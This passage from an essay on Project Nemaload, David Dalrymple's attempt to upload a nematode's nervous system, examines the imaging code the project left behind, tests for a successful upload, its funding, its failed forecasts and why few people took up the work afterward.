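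### What Nemaload left behind

The team's published work mostly concerns imaging. Its GitHub page lists fourteen repositories, and the programmers last updated most of them between June and November 2013. One is a control program for a light-field microscope. Another is a set of workflow tools that converts camera images into a standard scientific format and calculates the size, spacing and position of the microscope's tiny lenses, which are needed to reconstruct a three-dimensional image. It also traces a line along the middle of the worm's body, a first step towards digitally straightening a bent animal. Two more are copies of OpenWorm repositories, one containing a model of the worm and the other a script that converts neurons drawn in 3D graphics software into the format the model uses.

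NEMALOAD's most finished product seems to have been NEMASHOW, a website for browsing its light-field images and experimental light-sheet images. The site could mark neurons on the light-field images, though according to the documentation, users should treat the positions as "just a demo". The raw dataset was about 30 gigabytes, and the team offered copies on request.

Thirty gigabytes is not much data for this purpose. At four million pixels per image and 16 bits per pixel, it would hold about 3,750 images, or three minutes of film at 20 frames a second. Recording for the 25 hours needed to stimulate every neuron ten times would take about 14 terabytes under the same assumptions.

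Baudiš's slides list signal extraction, which turns images into a record of each neuron's activity, as still to do. The team later created a repository for it. His account of finished work includes theoretical research on the feedback loop but no stimulation of neurons. No stimulation data or working emulation from Nemaload appears to be public, so the project probably never ran the loop on a living worm.

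### How to recognise an upload

Dalrymple never wrote down a formal test of success. Writing as davidad, he pointed out that the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, typically needs months to turn even a clear goal into an objective judging procedure. He was not running a competition, and he already had his own criterion, "does it feel satisfying to me?" That criterion was a sensible way to decide what to work on next, but it would not have persuaded a sceptic.

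The test in Kaufman's *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, which uses two groups of worms trained in opposite ways, is much better, but it needs precautions against the problems above. The people who build the simulations should not know how each worm was trained or see how it behaves afterward, and they should build a separate model for each animal. Then they present the stimulus to each simulation and record which way it responds. The probability that ten simulations would all match their originals by guessing is 1 in 1,024. A model of the average worm would fail because it would give the same answer for both groups.

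Worms can learn within minutes, so measuring them with thousands of light pulses might alter the memory that the researchers were trying to copy. One way to check would be to return some worms to the dish after recording and see whether they still respond as they were trained to.

Easier tests can come first. Boyden and Körding suggest disabling an ion channel in the simulation and comparing it with a worm genetically edited to disable the same channel. A reader of Dalrymple's LessWrong post proposed a similar test in 2012, using genetic changes that would work first on the virtual worm and then on the real one. These tests are valuable because the model has to predict results it was not fitted to, but they would not show that it had copied an individual's memories.

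Lifelike movement is a much weaker test, as an episode in 2026 showed. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated fly walking around a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company joined a fly connectome, part of the fly's visual system and a model of its body using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error until it scores highly, in this case for walking like a fly.

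Brunton and colleagues built their worm-brained fly partly in reply. The fly walked, even though a worm has no legs and its brain cannot contain instructions for walking on six. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that his company's fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Brunton and colleagues said that a randomly wired network could replace the worm's, but they never tried one. Reviewers of the preprint at the journal eLife asked for this control, or for a version with the worm's connections shuffled. Two of them noted that a worm crawls with rhythmic movements, so its wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the worm's connectome contributed anything. It still proves that a convincing walk can come from the wrong animal's brain, so such a walk is not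 evidence of an upload.

Modellers could pass even the trained-worm test by using reinforcement learning to train a network to imitate each worm's behaviour. The simulations would differ in the right way without containing anything copied from the worms' nervous systems, so the builders must work from neural measurements alone.

### Copying without understanding

Dalrymple's method assumes that one can copy a nervous system without first working out what its parts are for. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, disputed this in 2023. He was responding to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Dalrymple's later plan to upload humans, but his examples included the worm.

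Byrnes argued that a model built from measured neurons will at first behave wrongly, and that its builders will not know why. They may have measured the wrong thing, or left out something they had no reason to think mattered. One of his examples was the group of neurons in mammals that release oxytocin in synchronised bursts during breastfeeding. Researchers took decades to reproduce the bursts in a model built from individual cells, even though they knew exactly what behaviour to look for and the cells were unusually easy to study. Someone who did not know about the bursts would have found it even harder.

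He also described how an animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick hours after eating it. Chemical changes in certain neurons begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last up to eight hours, apparently linking the taste to the later sickness. An experimenter who assumed that neurons' behavior depends only on the previous few seconds would find the recordings baffling.

One commenter replied that modellers could skip the cellular detail and use a very large amount of data to train an artificial network to reproduce the relationship between an animal's inputs and outputs. With enough data, this might capture the behaviour, but it raises the same doubt as the walking fly, because a network can match the behaviour it was trained on by quite different means from the animal's.

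For the worm, the loop is a better answer to Byrnes's objection. It compares the model with the animal at every neuron after every pulse, so the builders can trace an error to a particular cell long before anyone simulates a whole behaviour, even though they may not know what that cell does. Byrnes allowed that the worm's history was not decisive, noting that Dalrymple knew it intimately and was still hopeful about a human upload. Byrnes's objection is strongest for slow processes, because a series of 30-second trials could easily miss a change that takes hours. A simulation built from such trials might reproduce what a worm had already learned but be unable to learn anything new.

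## Why the project stopped and few took it up

Nemaload probably ended in the autumn of 2013, although later accounts often give 2012. Asterisk and the 2021 survey *Whole Brain Emulation* both say Dalrymple left the project in 2012, but in February 2013, 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple On Project NEMALOAD* described him as still working on it. In 2012 he took leave from his doctorate at Harvard and signed a research grant agreement with the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the technology investor Peter Thiel, so that he could continue independently. Later writers may have mistaken his leave from Harvard for the end of the project.

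The team's code also suggests that the project stopped in 2013. The setup instructions for NEMALOAD's image-browsing website mention a bug in the prerelease version of Mac OS X 10.9, so someone was still writing them not long before Apple released the finished system in October 2013. Most of the team's repositories have no changes after November 2013, and OpenWorm puts the end of the project in October. One repository on the Project Nemaload page, for working out a worm's posture from a stack of images, has a change dated 30 April 2014. That change probably doesn't mean the project was still active, because Dalrymple was an engineer at Twitter by May 2014, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation. A commenter who checked the page in December 2014 found nothing newer than April and concluded that the project had stalled.

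### About a tenth of the budget

Dalrymple has given the project's finances only to the nearest power of ten. Google co-founder Larry Page provided about $10,000 at the start, and Thiel then provided about $100,000. Finishing would have cost about $1 million, so Dalrymple raised roughly a tenth of what he needed. He says Thiel lost interest in seeing the project through, but doesn't say why.

Thiel's contribution was about as much as his foundation gave each of the dozens of young people in its fellowship programme. A million-dollar grant would have been unusual. The largest grants on the foundation's 2014 statement of grants to individuals and companies, hosted by ProPublica, were $350,000, and three of those went to companies through its science programme, Breakout Labs. Dalrymple is not on the list, which fits with his support having ended by then, although a grant paid through a university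 would not be listed either.

Dalrymple later wrote on Quora that with $1 million in seed money he would not have had to cancel the project when he did. This is believable, but he might still not have uploaded a worm if he had continued for longer.

### Two very confident forecasts

In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked Dalrymple to turn his estimate of two or three years into something people could check. He gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020. No such simulation existed by either date. *Whole Brain Emulation* reports that nobody entered these forecasts on PredictionBook, a website for registering predictions, but the original discussion links to both entries, and a later reader noted that both forecasts were wrong.

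A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Dalrymple's scores were

(0.76 − 0)² ≈ 0.58 and (0.998 − 0)² ≈ 0.996.

The second forecast was about as bad as a forecast can be. But the two shouldn't count as independent mistakes, because if nobody had uploaded a worm by 2020, nobody had done it by 2014 either.

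One reader objected at the time that 99.8% left too little room even for a disaster that disrupted civilisation. Dalrymple replied by splitting the remaining 0.2% into 0.04% for a disruption to neuroscience, including any to science or civilisation as a whole, and 0.16% for the worm being so hard to upload that it took eight years. At a constant rate, a 0.04% chance in eight years is only about 0.5% in a century. The 0.16% is even harder to defend, because he was commenting under a post that listed three earlier attempts to model the whole worm, none of them complete.

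The two parts add up to exactly 0.2%, so Dalrymple had assigned no probability to running out of money and having nobody else take over.

His numbers also imply that missing the first deadline would barely have reduced his confidence in meeting the second. He put the chance of missing the first at 24% and the chance of missing both at 0.2%. If 2014 arrived without a simulation, the chance of still having none in 2020 would then be 0.2/24, or less than 1%. Someone who thought the problem might be far harder than it looked would have lost more confidence after the first miss.

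Dalrymple knew about the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and agreed that he was probably committing it. "Unfortunately, being aware of the planning fallacy does not make it go away," he wrote. The reader suggested subtracting 10 to 15 percentage points from any technological forecast. That would have lowered the second forecast to 85–90% and its score to 0.72–0.81, which is still very poor. Another reader ignored the details of the project and considered how optimistic doctoral students usually are in their first year or two. He gave a 90% chance of no worm emulation by 2015, which scores 0.01.

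In 2021 Dalrymple admitted he had certainly been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, especially with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012. He said he had been even more overconfident that people would continue to work on it.

### What an academic stood to gain

One of Nemaload's stated goals was to inspire other projects. According to 33rd Square, Dalrymple also wanted to get mainstream thinkers discussing the ethics of human uploading before it arrived. But he thinks very little work towards a worm-uploading machine took place anywhere from 2014 to 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate on a summer internship in Boyden's laboratory looked into it for a month, which he guessed was 3 to 8% of the total global effort. If so, the world spent between one and five and a half person-years on the problem in those four years.

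Dalrymple was not involved by then and said he could not be sure of the reason. His best explanation was that the project was bad for an academic career. A biologist is better off choosing a project that needs an advance in only one narrow speciality, preferably their own. Nemaload needed advances in at least six areas: the worm's genetic engineering, its detailed anatomy, optical and electronic hardware, computer vision, mathematical modelling and the automated design of experiments. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all six would succeed would be only 53%. To be 99.8% sure of the whole project, he would have needed to be about 99.97% sure of each part.

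The project also offered little scientific reward, even if it succeeded completely. Passing the trained-worm test would show only that neural activity somehow encodes learned behaviour. Most neuroscientists already believe this, and Dalrymple thought the rest would be extremely hard to persuade.

Dalrymple foresaw part of this difficulty in 2012. Writing as davidad, he named some of the sceptics he expected to adjust their arguments if a worm upload succeeded. He imagined the physicist Roger Penrose and his collaborator Stuart Hameroff answering that only mammalian brains do quantum computation. He thought the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski could say that the details of how synapses release their chemicals matter only in vertebrates, and that the biologist PZ Myers could call the result "cute" and say it would never scale. None of them had said these things about Nemaload, and the prediction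 remains untested because no worm upload has succeeded. Some of the imagined replies would have been reasonable, since a worm upload would leave open whether mammalian neurons need a more detailed model.

Partial success would have brought even less, in Dalrymple's view. If a team had recorded half the neurons and found that their activity showed whether the worm was searching for food, it would have learned only what a biologist could see by looking at the worm. Methods papers introduce tools for other laboratories, but the apparatus would not have made a good one because most laboratories could answer their own questions more cheaply. They could engineer only the neurons they cared about to glow, hold the worms still and average over many animals, whereas an upload needed every component of the apparatus to work to its full specification.

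Finally, it was hard to present the project as a step towards treating disease. The worm is not the preferred animal for studying any human neurological disorder, and methods that rely on a tiny transparent body won't carry over to a brain with billions of neurons inside a skull. Dalrymple compared the project to landing on the Moon when the destination is Alpha Centauri. He thought it would be useful practice, but admitted that others might see it as climbing a tree to reach the Moon.

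He argued that a postdoctoral researcher might take on a project with one or two of these disadvantages, but that a responsible supervisor would steer them away from one with all three.

The medical argument is the weakest part of this explanation. It applies to much of worm neuroscience, and studying the worm has not generally been a bad career choice. Brenner won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for his work on it. The number of specialities involved and the lack of publishable intermediate results better explain why Nemaload in particular had so few successors. Asterisk gives another deterrent, the Human Brain Project, for which the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about a billion euros from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain. The project fell short of its goals and left brain simulation with something of a stigma.

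### Were the tools ready?

Asterisk's main explanation is that Dalrymple was too early, because in 2013 the tools for finding out what happens inside neurons either did not exist or were not ready for practical use. The dates support this, since he stopped just before most of the newer tools arrived. The GCaMP6 calcium sensors came out between 2013 and 2015. In 2014 the diSPIM light-sheet microscope doubled the imaging speed by using two lens assemblies at right angles, each with its own light source and camera, and the still faster SCAPE followed in 2015. The article also claims that the task is now possible, but this calls for some caution because its writer is building a worm simulation with the newer tools.

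The two explanations overlap, since Dalrymple also blames the microscopes of 2012. But tools were probably not the only obstacle, because nobody seems to have taken up the project soon after better ones arrived. In 2021, Dalrymple still could not find a publication that combined imaging of the full nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells.

Biologists had been using light to control worm neurons all along. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) dates the first light-sensitive proteins in the worm to 2005 and cites later experiments on particular neurons or circuits. Researchers found neurons that control how a worm steers towards chemicals (2012), others that store a memory of a chemical (2014), and a circuit that switches the animal's behaviour when oxygen levels change (2015). Dalrymple's explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern supports it only modestly,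 because single-circuit experiments are also much easier and would have been more common even if nobody had cared about careers.

The 2023 signal propagation atlas is a better test of Dalrymple's explanation, and it counts partly against him. Randi and colleagues did not upload a worm and covered only the head, yet *Nature* published their work. The paper had four authors, so combining the necessary genetics, optics and analysis did not require an enormous team, at least without the automated loop that Dalrymple wanted. It also appeared only two years after Yemini's colour-coding system, which suggests that a missing tool had been holding people back.

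Still, Dalrymple was right about what academic science rewards, and the atlas succeeded on those terms. He had underestimated how much half of his machine could interest neuroscientists. They were already arguing about how well the worm's wiring explains its activity, and the atlas gave them strong evidence. Because the researchers were not trying to copy any one animal, they could hold their worms still and pool the results.

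Michael Skuhersky's work fits both explanations. Dalrymple described him in 2021 as a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory who was explicitly working towards a worm upload, and said that the need to advance so many fields at once had eased since about 2018. In April 2024 Skuhersky defended his thesis on simulating the worm's nervous system, according to MIT's notice, *Michael Skuhersky Thesis Defense* (2024). So a supervisor was willing to let a student build a career on the problem, but only after the tools had improved. By then more established scientists were interested too. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, a 2023 proposal by Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, has 26 authors, including Skuhersky, Yemini and Zimmer.

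Nemaload would probably have missed its goal in 2013 even with the full million dollars, because it had no practical way to identify the neurons it recorded or to process the images fast enough to choose the next target. The poor rewards better explain why hardly anyone came back to the problem after 2015, when the microscopes had improved. Dalrymple seems to have given both explanations in a talk at a 2020 workshop. One participant remembered him saying that the attempt had failed for technical reasons, and that someone could now create the technology but nobody was interested in it.

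### Why Dalrymple did not go back

By the time the tools improved, Dalrymple had other priorities. In 2012 he had told LessWrong readers, "I'm just not worried about AI risk," and reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had approved Nemaload as "just cool science, at least for now". Dalrymple later marked the comment as one he no longer endorsed.

The 2020 workshop was about AI risk, and the same participant wrote afterwards that it was a good thing nobody had built a precise model of even a worm's brain. Replying as Davidad, Dalrymple said he had never believed that. He wished more neuroscientists were trying to understand the whole worm down to its individual cells, but he felt less compelled to do it himself than to do work that bore more directly on AI safety. Uploading humans might eventually help with safety, he wrote, but that would be irrelevant if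 someone built a general artificial intelligence from scratch by the middle of the century. He considered research on simple nervous systems weakly good for AI safety, because it might conceivably help people interpret how artificial networks make decisions.

This change of mind probably didn't end Nemaload, but it explains much better why Dalrymple, the project's most committed advocate, did not restart it. He ran out of money and went to work at Twitter, an unlikely move if he had left worm research because he was worried about AI.

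Dalrymple later returned to uploading, but with humans as the goal. In 2023 he gave a talk called *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* at a workshop on whole brain emulation, and that year Byrnes and others debated Dalrymple's plan for a human upload. A ten-year deadline makes the worm harder to justify as a first step, because perfecting the method on worms before moving to fish and mice could easily take the whole decade before the work reached people.

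### Where the money goes now

Interest in simulating brains has grown since then, but recent projects mostly leave out the measurements that Dalrymple wanted. Boyden and Körding called for such measurements in The Transmitter in 2025. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a worm model that builds on the kind OpenWorm developed and runs on Loihi 2, a chip designed to imitate networks of neurons. Special hardware may make such simulations more efficient, but it does not supply the missing synaptic weights.

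Wiring diagrams still attract large sums. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports on Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome and who now wants to make the technology available across biology. The effort's $19 million is about 19 times Nemaload's entire planned budget. It is also the sort of project that Dalrymple thought academics could win support for, a tool that many other laboratories can see a use for. Much of the work on joining a connectome to a simulated body has also moved to the fly, which Brunton and colleagues call an ideal animal for studying how brain and body interact.

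Others have skipped small animals. In November 2026 Stanford launched an initiative to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model to be trained on data that the researchers plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether it is useful or feasible. No project with comparable backing appears to have tried to upload a worm.
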